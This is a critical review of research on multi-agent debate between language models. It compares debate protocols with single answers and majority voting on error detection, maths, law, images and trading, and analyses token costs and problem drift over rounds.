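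*V*_collaborative ≤ *V*_consensus ≤ *R*(*X*₀) = *V*_competitive

This ordering is weaker than it looks because it compares the worst equilibrium of competition with the best equilibria of the other two. In its best equilibrium, competition could also beat *R*(*X*₀). Much of collaboration's advantage also follows from its definition, which assumes that the debaters' goal is to be informative.

The condition for a strict gain is wrong as stated, because informative messages reduce errors only if they reverse some verdicts. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of a verdict, and the messages lower this to 80% a third of the time and raise it to 95% otherwise. The verdict never changes, so the error rate stays at 10%.

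### The collaborative protocol

The protocol that Chen and colleagues built from this analysis works as follows:

1. Two models answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands and no debate takes place.
2. If they disagree, each model defends its own answer over several rounds. The prompt asks for "collaborative truth-seeking with adversarial robustness".
3. In each turn, a debater proposes two to four tests that could settle the question and applies them to both sides. It supports its points with quotations from the task, and states the opponent's strongest correct point. It ends with a self-audit, which names one way its own argument might fail, and a confidence between 0 and 1.
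4. A program marks each quotation as verified if it matches the original text exactly.
5. A judge, running on the same model as the first debater, reads the whole transcript and decides.

The debaters still take sides, so the protocol is closer to judged debate than its name suggests. It differs from the competitive version mainly in the prompt's instructions for handling the other side's arguments.

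### Results on error detection

Chen and colleagues report mainly F2 scores, which penalise missed errors more heavily than false alarms. The formula is F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision, the share of flagged responses that contain an error, and *R* is now recall, the share of errors that the judge flags. The table gives F2 in per cent. The first model in each pair also acts as judge, and "Best single" is the average of the better model working alone.

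| Pair | Maths | Facts | Answerability | Collaborative average | Best single | Consensus average | Competitive average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 90.1 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 86.3 | 82.2 | 85.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 89.9 | 89.0 | 79.7 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 85.5 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 89.2 | 83.0 | 65.5 | 79.2 | 82.2 | 75.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 89.3 | 89.4 | 67.9 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 78.6 | 63.6 |
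| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 90.5 | 83.9 | 71.8 | 82.1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 90.1 | 87.7 | 76.4 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 57.0 |

The first three columns of scores are for the collaborative protocol, which has the highest average of the three kinds of debate in every row. Compared with the better single model, it gains three to four points in three rows, roughly ties in two, and loses three points when GPT-4o-mini debates the much weaker Mistral Small. The first two rows use the same two models with the judge swapped. The swap hardly affects the collaborative score but changes the competitive score by 24 points, so the very low competitive scores depend heavily on the judge.

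Chen and colleagues repeated the first four rows ten times with random sampling. Collaborative debate beat consensus debate by 0.6 to 2.6 points on average, and the differences were too consistent to be luck. It beat the better single model by 2.6, 2.1 and 2.5 points in three rows, but in the other, GPT-4o-mini with Mistral Small, it trailed by 1.5 points.

### What the F2 score rewards

Because 62% of the responses contain errors, F2 favours a judge that flags too many responses. Flagging every response without reading it would give a precision of about 0.62, a recall of 1 and an F2 of about 89%, which is higher than every average in the table above.

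The published scores include both F2 and F1, which weights precision and recall equally, so the underlying counts can be calculated. The next table gives these counts for answerability in the first row, where collaboration brought its largest gain. Of the 140 responses, 87 contain an error and 53 do not.

| Method | Errors found (of 87) | False alarms (of 53) | F2 (%) | Right verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
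| GPT-4o-mini alone | 68 | 39 | 74.7 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 62 | 33 | 70.0 | 58.6 |
| Competitive debate | 32 | 12 | 40.8 | 52.1 |
| Consensus debate | 74 | 39 | 80.3 | 62.9 |
| Collaborative debate | 78 | 42 | 83.3 | 63.6 |
| Flagging everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 | 62.1 |

Collaborative debate found ten more errors than GPT-4o-mini alone and raised three more false alarms, a modest but useful gain overall. Its 43-point lead over competitive debate falls to 11 points when measured by correct verdicts, and it was correct only slightly more often than a rule that flags every response. On the maths problems, it flagged 135 of the 140 responses.

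The choice of score can reverse a comparison. DeepSeek-R1 alone reached the right verdict on 80% of the maths problems, while its collaborative debate with Llama did so on 74%. But the debate had the higher F2, 90.1% against 84.7%, because it missed fewer errors. A user who can tolerate many false alarms may be better served by the debate, but its higher F2 is weaker evidence that the debaters worked out who was right.

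### The comparison at equal budget

Chen and colleagues also gave the baselines more compute, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama. Self-consistency soon stopped improving. At about 14,700 tokens per item, enough for 14 samples from one model, it still scored below collaborative debate for both models. A vote that pooled repeated answers from both models levelled off at an average F2 of about 82% by 28 calls. Collaborative debate scored 86.3% in the single run and averaged 83.5% over ten runs, so it led the larger vote by about 1.5 to 4 points.

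This meets the sceptics' demand for an equal budget better than most earlier work. But a majority vote is a weak baseline under F2, because it returns the most common verdict while F2 rewards catching errors. Flagging a response whenever at least one sample flagged it would catch more errors and might score higher without any debate.

Outside error detection, the evidence is weaker. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B on AIME 2024, 30 problems from a mathematics competition for strong school students. With four or eight calls, collaborative debate solved three problems and the better single model solved four. With 16 calls, debate solved six and the single model four. On GSM8K, debate had no advantage. On a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against collaborative debate and between 10% and 32% of the time against the single models, though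 a system that refused every request would also do well on that measure.

### Instructions and incentives

The propositions describe agents with payoffs, but the debaters in these experiments are fixed models that follow a prompt. Telling a model to seek the truth or to win does not give it a payoff for informing the judge or for winning, so the experiments compare the effects of different instructions, not different payoffs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol relies on prompting and propose training debaters on a reward for the information they add.

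The instructions change what the models write. When the models' first answers differed, an independent rater found the largest share of supported claims in collaborative transcripts and the largest share of contradicted claims in competitive ones. In consensus debates, whether a side prevailed had little to do with whether it was right. These findings are consistent with the view that debate needs the right rules and participants, even if the differences arise because the models obey their prompts.

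It is less clear which part of the protocol matters. Removing the quotation check, the stated confidence and the self-audit lowered the average F2 for Llama and GPT-4o-mini only from 86.2% to 85.6%. The rule that skips the debate when the models agree accounts for some of the benefit, since competitive debate also improved when Chen and colleagues added that rule, though it still scored lower than collaborative debate. The choice of participants matters more. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini averaged 80.9% under the collaborative rules, compared with 82.2% for a single copy.

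The size of the advantage also depends on how well the rival protocol runs. In their conference abstract, Chen and colleagues claim gains over earlier protocols of "up to 10 percentage points". In an appendix to the full paper, consensus debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama averages an F2 of 75.4%, which would leave a gap of that size. In the main results, the same models score at least 85.0% in consensus debate, and the gap is about one point.

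### Tests of better rules and mixed teams

A later paper, *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026), changed only the rules and kept a single model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The usual protocol does not require any agent to examine a particular answer. The paper added a step before each revision in which every agent writes advice to every other agent about that agent's reasoning. The advice may support, rebut, refine or question the reasoning, and the recipient may ignore it.

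The table gives the accuracy of the final majority vote among four agents after four revisions. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Procedure | AIME 2024–26 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | TruthfulQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.6 | 52.9 | 76.5 |
| Same general instructions, no advice | 30.0 | 54.7 | 76.8 |
| With one-to-one advice | 34.8 | 56.7 | 78.0 |

The average gain is 3.5 points, and the middle row suggests that less than a point of it comes from the wording of the prompt. This supports the claim that the form of the exchange matters, even between copies of one model. However, four agents write 12 pieces of advice before each revision, which raises the number of model calls from 20 to 68. Bao and colleagues report that experiments with a controlled number of calls also favour their method. Their main comparison is only between debate methods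 and does not include a vote over independent answers, so it does not settle the sceptics' main objection.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* tests the case for mixed teams more directly, using 80 teams of three different small models that debated for two exchanges. The control for each team was a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Across four tasks, debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Debate trailed by nearly the same margin on a second set of problems, while larger teams with four different models roughly tied with their controls.

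Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies, as the defenders would expect. But voting over the same mixture of models helped at least as much. The mixed teams used Du and colleagues' protocol, not the collaborative one, so the result does not refute Chen and colleagues. It does mean that a mixed debate has to beat a mixed vote, which Chen and colleagues' debate did by a small margin.

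### Agents that train for debate

Training can give agents the incentive that a prompt cannot. The method in *Learning from Self-Debate* samples eight answers to a maths problem from a model and picks two of them, one with the most common result and one with the second most common. The model reads both and answers again. In both rounds, it receives a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of maths problems for a vote over five agents' first answers and for the same agents after one exchange.

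| Model | Ordinary training: vote / debate (%) | Debate training: vote / debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8 / 33.6 | 34.1 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8 / 52.9 | 54.2 / 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2 / 53.6 | 56.7 / 61.6 |

With the largest model, the exchange lowered the score by 0.6 points before training and raised it by 4.9 points after. This is good evidence that training can change debating models' neutrality between right and wrong arguments. However, the comparison between debate and voting is unequal because the debate uses ten answers and the vote uses five.

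This debate uses as many tokens as 10 + 20*r* independent answers by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, or nearly 30 if the solutions are much longer than the questions. A vote over 32 answers from the same trained 8B model scored 93.6% on AMC 2023, another school competition, while the debate scored 88.0%. The vote also led by 5.5 points on AIME 2024 and by 2.2 on AIME 2025. Training made the exchange useful, but voting over more answers still scored higher with a similar number of tokens.

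*Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) uses debates to train a single model without reference answers. A model that improves this way can then answer questions alone, so debate requires extra computation only during training.

### Questions without a fixed right answer

Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, concede most of the sceptics' points about questions with known answers. They locate the value of debate in "defeasible" domains, where better reasoning can in principle defeat any position, as in ethics. Each of their agents keeps an explicit list of claims, evidence and assumptions, gives each a strength between 0 and 1, and revises the list under criticism. No claim may be stronger than the weakest item it depends on. With the default settings, the strength of the overall thesis is

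*s* = *s̄* × *n* / (*n* + 1)

where *s̄* is the average strength of the *n* claims that support it. Voting cannot produce such a record of which objections an argument has survived, so the comparison with self-consistency loses much of its force here. The difficulty is to tell whether the debate has improved anything. Three claims with an average strength of 0.8 give a thesis strength of 0.60, and nine give 0.72, so an agent can raise its score by adding claims that are no better than the old ones. Giovannelli and Kent rely on cross-examination to remove inflated claims, but they also find that the adjudicator's value system determines the overall course of the debate.

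## Whether the gains carry over to other tasks and models

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from a narrow range of tasks and models. Motger and colleagues reviewed 141 studies that appeared up to mid-2025 and found that most tested debate on general knowledge, mathematics or formal reasoning, where answers are easy to mark. Of the 151 debate procedures in those studies, 78.1% used models from OpenAI's GPT family and 81.5% ran debates between copies of a single model. Each procedure also combines about a dozen design decisions, and when a study doesn't report some of them, it is hard to tell why its results differ from another's.

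Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, objected that the published gains might not generalise. Researchers had tested different methods on different tasks, such as mathematics, translation or programming, and sometimes on datasets they had made themselves. Many of these tests compared debate only with a single answer from a model that had not been told to reason.

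### Five methods on the same nine benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. One was the protocol of Du and colleagues. In the method of Liang and colleagues, one agent must disagree and a judge decides. Exchange-of-Thought gives agents different personalities and takes their confidence into account, ChatEval gives them different roles, and AgentVerse chooses roles to fit the task. Each debate used about six model calls.

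The table shows some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini. HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. A majority vote is not possible on these tasks because two correct programs can look quite different. The last column is the average over all nine benchmarks.

| Method | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | HumanEval (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare single answer | 65.3 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 | 71.4 |
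| Step-by-step answer | 80.7 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 95.7 | 74.0 | – | – |
| Du and colleagues | 74.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 | 74.3 |
| Liang and colleagues | 75.5 | 90.9 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 67.9 | 91.4 | 75.9 | 73.8 | 73.1 |
| ChatEval | 79.1 | 93.6 | 69.4 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 92.7 | 64.5 | 85.6 | 75.7 |

Zhang and colleagues compared each method with a single step-by-step answer across four models and nine benchmarks, which gave 36 comparisons per method. They repeated the runs three times and counted only statistically significant differences as wins or losses. The methods won between 0% and 13.9% of these comparisons and lost between 27.8% and 77.8%. Liang and colleagues' method won none, and ChatEval lost the fewest.

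Debate looks much better when compared with a single model's bare answer. The paper reports that the five debate methods beat the bare answer in 34 of 45 comparisons using GPT-4o-mini, although its printed averages show 32 wins and a tie. Four of the five methods have average scores between those of the bare answer and the step-by-step answer, so they beat the first and lose to the second. On MMLU, telling a single model to think step by step added 15 points to the bare answer's score, while the debate method of Du and colleagues added nine with six times as many calls.

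The prompts may also have put debate at a disadvantage, because Zhang and colleagues used each method's published prompts, which do not all ask for step-by-step reasoning. When they added that instruction to the protocol of Du and colleagues, debate beat the single step-by-step answer on eight of nine benchmarks. But it still trailed self-consistency on five of the seven benchmarks where voting is possible, and voting was also ahead in Choi and colleagues' averages. The low win rates against step-by-step answers therefore reflect the prompts more than the exchange between agents, and the comparison with voting is the more serious problem for debate.

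The results also vary by task. AgentVerse beat the step-by-step answer by more than seven points on HumanEval, as its designers had found, but lost to it on MBPP, the other set of programming tasks. Requiring one agent to disagree suits puzzles where the first answer is usually wrong, but it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 20 points on MATH, where the model's first answer is usually right.

### Mixing models

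Zhang and colleagues suspected that copies of one model gain too little from debating one another, and proposed a change that can be added to any debate method. Their change, called Heter-MAD, picks a model at random from a set of candidates each time an agent has to respond. With two candidate models, it raised the score of every method they tried by between 2.7% and 8.2%.

These gains are relative to the average of the method's scores with each model alone. If a method scores 80% with one model and 70% with another, a mixed team that scores 78% is 4% better than the 75% average but worse than the method with the first model alone. None of the mixed teams reached the 77.0% that GPT-4o-mini averaged with a single step-by-step answer. Heter-MAD is therefore useful mainly to someone who does not know which model is better for the task.

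A later benchmark study, *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. It compared mixed teams of three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, with teams of copies of one model, using three debate methods on text and on images. The mixed team beat the best team of copies in one of the six comparisons and tied with it in another. It always did much better than the worst team of copies.

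### How far the settings move the results

Debate methods have more settings than a plain vote, and an early study found that one sentence in the prompt could change their ranking. The study, *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), compared debate with other ways of prompting GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, three of them medical. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, the best version of Du and colleagues' protocol scored 64% and Liang and colleagues' method scored 58%. Medprompt, which shows the model worked examples, shuffles the answer options and takes a vote, scored 65% without debate.

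Smit and colleagues then told the agents to agree with one another a given percentage of the time. On 376 medical questions, changing that percentage improved accuracy by about 15% for Liang and colleagues' method and about 5% for Du and colleagues' protocol, but hardly affected ChatEval. When the agents were told to agree 90% of the time, Liang and colleagues' method went from last place on MedQA to first.

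That result is less favourable to debate than it looks. The 376 questions used to choose the setting were part of MedQA, so the final test was not entirely new. An agent told to agree nine times out of ten also rarely disagrees, although Liang and colleagues designed the method to encourage disagreement. Strong disagreement worked best on their counter-intuitive puzzles, but there were only 50 of them. Choosing the right level of agreement in advance requires knowing how often the first answer is likely to be wrong.

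Smit and colleagues also tested whether good settings carry over to new questions. They used six datasets, three medical and three general, and ran each system on each dataset with the settings that had worked best on the other two of the same kind. On the medical questions, every system except Liang and colleagues' beat a single agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt did best. On the general questions, a single agent beat everything except self-consistency and Liang and colleagues' method. The agreement level chosen for GPT-3.5 also worked on GPT-4, but not on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from another company. These models are old, so the exact percentages no longer matter much, but the experiment shows why a score after tuning on one dataset poorly predicts the score on the next.

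More recent work has found similar effects from settings that many papers barely mention. Researchers often give each agent a persona, such as a careful analyst, to make the debate more varied. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* tested 23 open models and found that three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA, compared with a debate without personas. More varied personas recovered part of the loss. The personas were deliberately eccentric (one was a Zen master who speaks in riddles), so ordinary job titles may do less harm.

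Technical faults can matter as much as the design. A debate transcript grows with every round and can exceed the amount of text a model is set up to read. The software may then cut the transcript without reporting an error. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, correcting this fault took debate from trailing an equal-budget vote by 1.8 points to matching it. Marking can also go wrong, because agents often quote one another before giving their own answer, and a program that records the first answer it finds may mark the wrong one.

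### Thirteen datasets, with text and images

To remove such differences between studies, Li and colleagues tested three debate methods under the same conditions. They used up to 500 questions from each of 13 datasets covering knowledge, mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning. Their nine models are small or date from 2024. Two of the methods come from Du and colleagues and from Liang and colleagues. The third, DMAD, gives each agent a different way of reasoning. On text, for example, one agent reasons step by step, another starts from a general principle and a third writes a program. The table gives averages over seven text datasets and six image datasets.

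| Model | Bare answer (%) | Step by step (%) | Self-consistency (%) | Du and colleagues (%) | Liang and colleagues (%) | DMAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Text** | | | | | | |
| Llama3.1-8B | 51.0 | 51.1 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 | 42.6 |
| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 59.9 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 58.3 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
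| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 | 64.9 |
| **Images** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 41.7 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 39.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 19.0 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 50.9 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4 | 46.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 |

On text tasks, the protocol of Du and colleagues beat a single step-by-step answer with every model, by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues got worse results with the published prompts. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini on MMLU, but a single answer without a step-by-step prompt scored 65.3% in one and 82.2% in the other. A debate that gained nine points over the lower baseline would still score below the higher one. The prompts behind the higher score probably left the model free to reason before it answered.

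Debate's lead over self-consistency is smaller. Debate was ahead by 0.5 to 1.3 points with four of the five models, but it used six answers per question and self-consistency used five. The difference in token use is even larger.

Li and colleagues conclude that debate helps more with reasoning than with knowledge. With Qwen2.5-14B, debate gained 4.4 points over the bare answer on MATH but only 1.0 on MMLU. Its gains over self-consistency, which takes a majority vote among sampled answers, were 1.4 and 1.2 points, so almost all of the difference between the two benchmarks comes from the points that voting alone adds on MATH.

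Other differences between tasks remain when debate is compared with voting. On MedQA's medical licensing questions, the protocol of Du and colleagues scored higher than self-consistency with all five models, by 0.6 to 3.8 points. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, it scored lower than self-consistency with all five, and lower even than the bare answer. Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite with two of the same models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The margins for those two models are only about a point in the newer study, so neither result is a safe basis for predicting how debate will perform on hard science questions.

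DMAD gave the best average on images with all five models, although on text it did worse than a single step-by-step answer every time. Li and colleagues suggest that images contain more information for different perspectives to combine. Another explanation is that step-by-step reasoning often hurt these models on images. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology slides, it reduced GPT-4o-mini's score from 39.6% to 14.4%. Self-consistency, which votes over step-by-step answers, scored 18.0%. DMAD, which has one of its three agents answer image questions directly, scored 37.5%.

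Without PathVQA, GPT-4o-mini averages 45.8% with DMAD, 45.3% with a direct answer and 44.3% with self-consistency. DMAD's larger leads with LLaVA-Next and InternVL3-14B suggest that it does improve on simpler methods for some models. To find out how much of that improvement comes from debate, researchers would have to compare DMAD with a vote over direct answers, or over answers from the same mixture of strategies. The study's most striking gain on images is probably a misprint. In the text and table, debate raises InternVL3-14B from 40.2% to 54.2% on a set of visual puzzles, but the average printed in the same row is correct only if the score was 45.2%.

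### Law, and the question of which models benefit

Legal reasoning is a useful test because it requires both exact reading and general reasoning. *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from a competition based on Japanese law. The model reads one or more articles of a statute and must decide whether a statement follows from them. For instance, one article lets an adult under guardianship cancel a contract unless it is for daily necessities. It does not follow that the guardian can cancel a purchase of daily necessities, so the right answer to that statement is no.

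Three agents with different expert personas discussed each question. They then either negotiated until enough of them agreed or ranked the possible answers in a vote. The table averages results from three years of the competition, which had 264 questions in total.

| Model | Single answer (%) | Self-consistency (%) | Debate, then consensus (%) | Debate, then vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |
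| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |

The gains for the two middle models are among the largest in the recent literature. Qwen3-8B with debate did about as well as the much larger Qwen3-32B on its own. But the self-consistency vote used only three samples, and the researchers set the randomness of the model's output very low. Several single-agent methods scored exactly the same in all three runs, so there was almost no disagreement for the vote to resolve. A vote over more varied answers might have closed part of the gap with debate.

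Nguyen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models' ability. They argue that Llama3.1-8B is too weak to spot mistakes, so its agents confirm one another's errors, while Qwen3-32B is already so good that debate adds little. The explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. The only weak model is also the only one from outside the Qwen family, so its result could reflect the model family rather than ability. Qwen3-32B also still got one question in ten wrong, which left debate room to improve it.

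In *AICCE* (2026), which describes a system for checking compliance with rules, debate improved the weaker models most, including the same Llama3.1-8B that it harmed on legal questions. Stronger models such as GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, changed less. The system starts a debate only in some cases, and the stronger models triggered fewer. Both studies found little benefit for the strongest models they tested, but their results for weaker models differ.

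The model that does better alone does not always do better in a debate. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared versions of Claude and Pixtral on questions about photographs of everyday scenes. Pixtral did better alone and under DMAD, but Claude did better in a debate with assigned sides and a judge. A team that picks its model by a benchmark score may therefore pick the wrong one for its debate method.

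### Tasks where no vote is possible

Debate should have the most to offer on open-ended tasks, because majority voting, the alternative that needs the least compute, can't be applied to outputs such as essays. But the evidence is also weakest for these tasks. According to Motger and colleagues, studies of legal argument, negotiation and creative writing mostly rely on models as judges or on qualitative assessment. A model judge may rate a text higher merely because it sounds more carefully thought out.

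Biographies are a partial exception, because a judge can check their claims against a reference. In 2023, Du and colleagues found that debate brought a gain of nearly eight points on biographies of computer scientists. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* used a similar task with 40 computer scientists and a panel of model judges that took no part in the debates. Across its 23 small models, 54.6% of the claims that the judges could check were correct without debate and 55.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The earlier gain did not carry over to these models, though it may still be right for GPT-3.5, since the two studies used different models and scoring.

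The same study reports 64.6% for its control of nine independent samples. This is hard to interpret as a success for voting, because if judges score nine separate biographies, the average should be close to the score for a single biography.

Investment tasks can be scored without relying on a judge's taste. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) had agents divide money among up to 35 stocks at the start of a quarter, using the previous quarter's data. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each agent specialised in an area such as company valuations or price patterns, and the agents criticised one another's portfolios before revising their own. The researchers then calculated what the final portfolio would have earned in the real market between 2021 and 2025.

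GPT-5 graded the agents' reasoning for logic, evidence, attention to alternatives and causal argument. More detailed prompts raised the average grade from 0.72 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. But across 210 runs, the grade had almost no correlation with the return (0.03) or with the Sharpe ratio (0.07), which measures return relative to risk. Debate portfolios beat an equal split among the available stocks only 33% of the time.

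The grades in those 210 runs were fairly similar, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Markets are also an unusually hard test, since prices already reflect most public information and better reasoning about it may earn nothing. The result is still a reason for caution on other open-ended tasks, because a study that measured only the quality of the arguments would have reported a large improvement.

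Debate on portfolios can also be compared with a program that averages the agents' separate proposals. With the prompts that gave the best returns, adding a round of criticism reduced risk but also tended to reduce returns, partly because the agents kept more cash. In a smaller comparison, debate had a higher Sharpe ratio than averaging (0.76 against 0.58), but the comparison used only three market scenarios, and the uncertainty is larger than the difference.

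The clearest improvement came from limiting the agents' influence on one another. When two agents' portfolios became too similar, the program made them revise again and allowed them to change their original proposals by no more than 10%. This raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14 across 35 scenarios. Asking the agents to keep disagreeing had no measurable effect. With a third agent, the gain fell to 0.04, which could be chance. Huang and colleagues tried many variations, so a single gain of 0.14 may not replicate, but it does fit the sceptics' view that the value of debate comes from independent proposals.

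### Current reasoning models

Apparently no one has published a test of whether discussion-style debate makes the leading reasoning models of 2026 more accurate. Most of the studies above use models with fewer than 35 billion parameters or models from 2024. One reason is cost. Another is that frontier models already answer nearly every question on the usual benchmarks correctly, as *Beyond Symmetric Agents* points out. This leaves debate little to improve, so a fair test would need harder questions.

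The closest evidence on accuracy is mixed and indirect. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, gained little from collaborative debate in Chen and colleagues' error-detection tests. Tran and Kiela found that single agents beat multi-agent systems, including debate, on multi-step questions when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens. But their prompts told each debater to think privately and write down only its answer, and the critic also passed on only a corrected answer. Du and colleagues' side experiment suggests that debate loses most of its value when agents share answers without reasons, so Tran and Kiela's result is weak evidence about debates in which agents explain themselves.

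In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) used current models, but not to measure accuracy. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 political and social questions with fixed answer options. The agents ran on various combinations of three versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. At each turn, Qian prompted the agents to give a friendly, neutral or hostile reply. Agents reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 10% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet 92% to 97% of their final choices were the same as their first.

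If these models are as steady on factual questions as on questions of opinion, debate will rarely change an answer, whether right or wrong, and the result will be close to a vote on the first answers. That is far from certain, because a question of opinion may contain no error for another agent to point out, whereas a flaw in a proof gives a model a definite reason to change its mind.

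## What more agents and more rounds cost and bring

Even a debate that changes no answers has to be paid for, and its price rises faster than the number of agents.

### Why cost grows faster than the group

Suppose *N* agents answer a question of *Q* tokens and then debate for *T* rounds. Each answer is *L* tokens long, and in every round each agent reads the question and all *N* answers from the round before, including its own. The group then processes:

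tokens read = *NQ* + *TN*(*Q* + *NL*)

tokens written = *N*(*T* + 1)*L*

The first *NQ* covers the independent answers, which the agents write before they have any messages to read. In each later round, each of the *N* agents reads *N* answers, which gives the term *TN*²*L*. The table gives the results for three rounds, a 200-token question and 400-token answers.

| Method | Model calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
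|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, 5 agents | 20 | 34,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 independent answers | 20 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Debate, 10 agents | 40 | 128,000 | 16,000 |
| 40 independent answers | 40 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

Doubling the group from five agents to ten doubles the calls and the text written but quadruples the squared term, from 30,000 tokens to 120,000. The debate between five agents uses as many tokens in total as 70 independent answers, and the debate between ten uses as many as 240.

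Providers usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for tokens it reads, so debate costs less relative to independent answers than the token counts suggest. If a written token costs five times as much, the smaller debate costs about as much as 34 independent answers and the larger one about as much as 95. Debate costs more if agents reread the whole transcript in every round instead of only the latest answers. The five agents then read 64,000 tokens instead of 34,000, and the cost also grows quadratically with the number of rounds.

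Debate also takes longer. Agents that answer independently can all work at the same time, but agents in a debate must wait for the previous answers before they can respond. The initial answers plus three rounds of debate therefore take four steps in sequence, however many computers are available.

### What extra rounds bring

Most published gains come in the early rounds. Tillmann's *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) covers studies in which accuracy peaked at the second round or levelled off at about the third or fourth. One system that searched a tree of possible answers levelled off at the fifth. Accuracy on easy tasks tended to peak after one or two rounds, while harder tasks benefited from more.

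These plateaus are less precise than they look. Many of the studies stopped at three or four rounds, so they could not have found a later peak, and few reported margins of error. One study that ran ten rounds found a slight decline, then a sudden improvement between the ninth and the tenth, which may be noise. Still, Tillmann concludes that too many rounds usually lower accuracy, and Choi and colleagues' averages also mostly fell as debates went on.

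*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026) reports the opposite trend in more than 10,000 groups of agents that repeatedly exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, communication made the groups more accurate, and in the fitted model the agents with the right answer influenced the others most. This is evidence that communication can move agents toward the right answer, but not that it improves accuracy more than spending the same number of tokens on independent answers.

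### Problem drift

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what happens when a debate continues for longer than it needs to. Three agents with different expert personas, all running on Llama-3.1-70B, debated for seven rounds and voted on a solution after each one. If *M*ᵣ is the score of the solution after round *r*, the change in that round is

FOCUSᵣ = *M*ᵣ − *M*ᵣ₋₁

The sum of these changes is the difference between a later score and the starting score. Becker and colleagues call a negative sum "problem drift". On a multiple-choice question, the score is 1 or 0, so drift means the group started with the right answer and later switched to a wrong one.

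The table compares solutions after the seventh round with those after the first, for seven of the ten tasks. The last column covers every debate that drifted at any point and gives the share that later returned to its earlier score or better.

| Task | Improved (%) | Worsened (%) | Recovered after drifting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2 | 69.9 | 8.5 |
| Summaries (XSum) | 37.9 | 54.1 | 19.0 |
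| Multi-step yes-or-no questions (StrategyQA) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0 | 8.7 | 25.9 |
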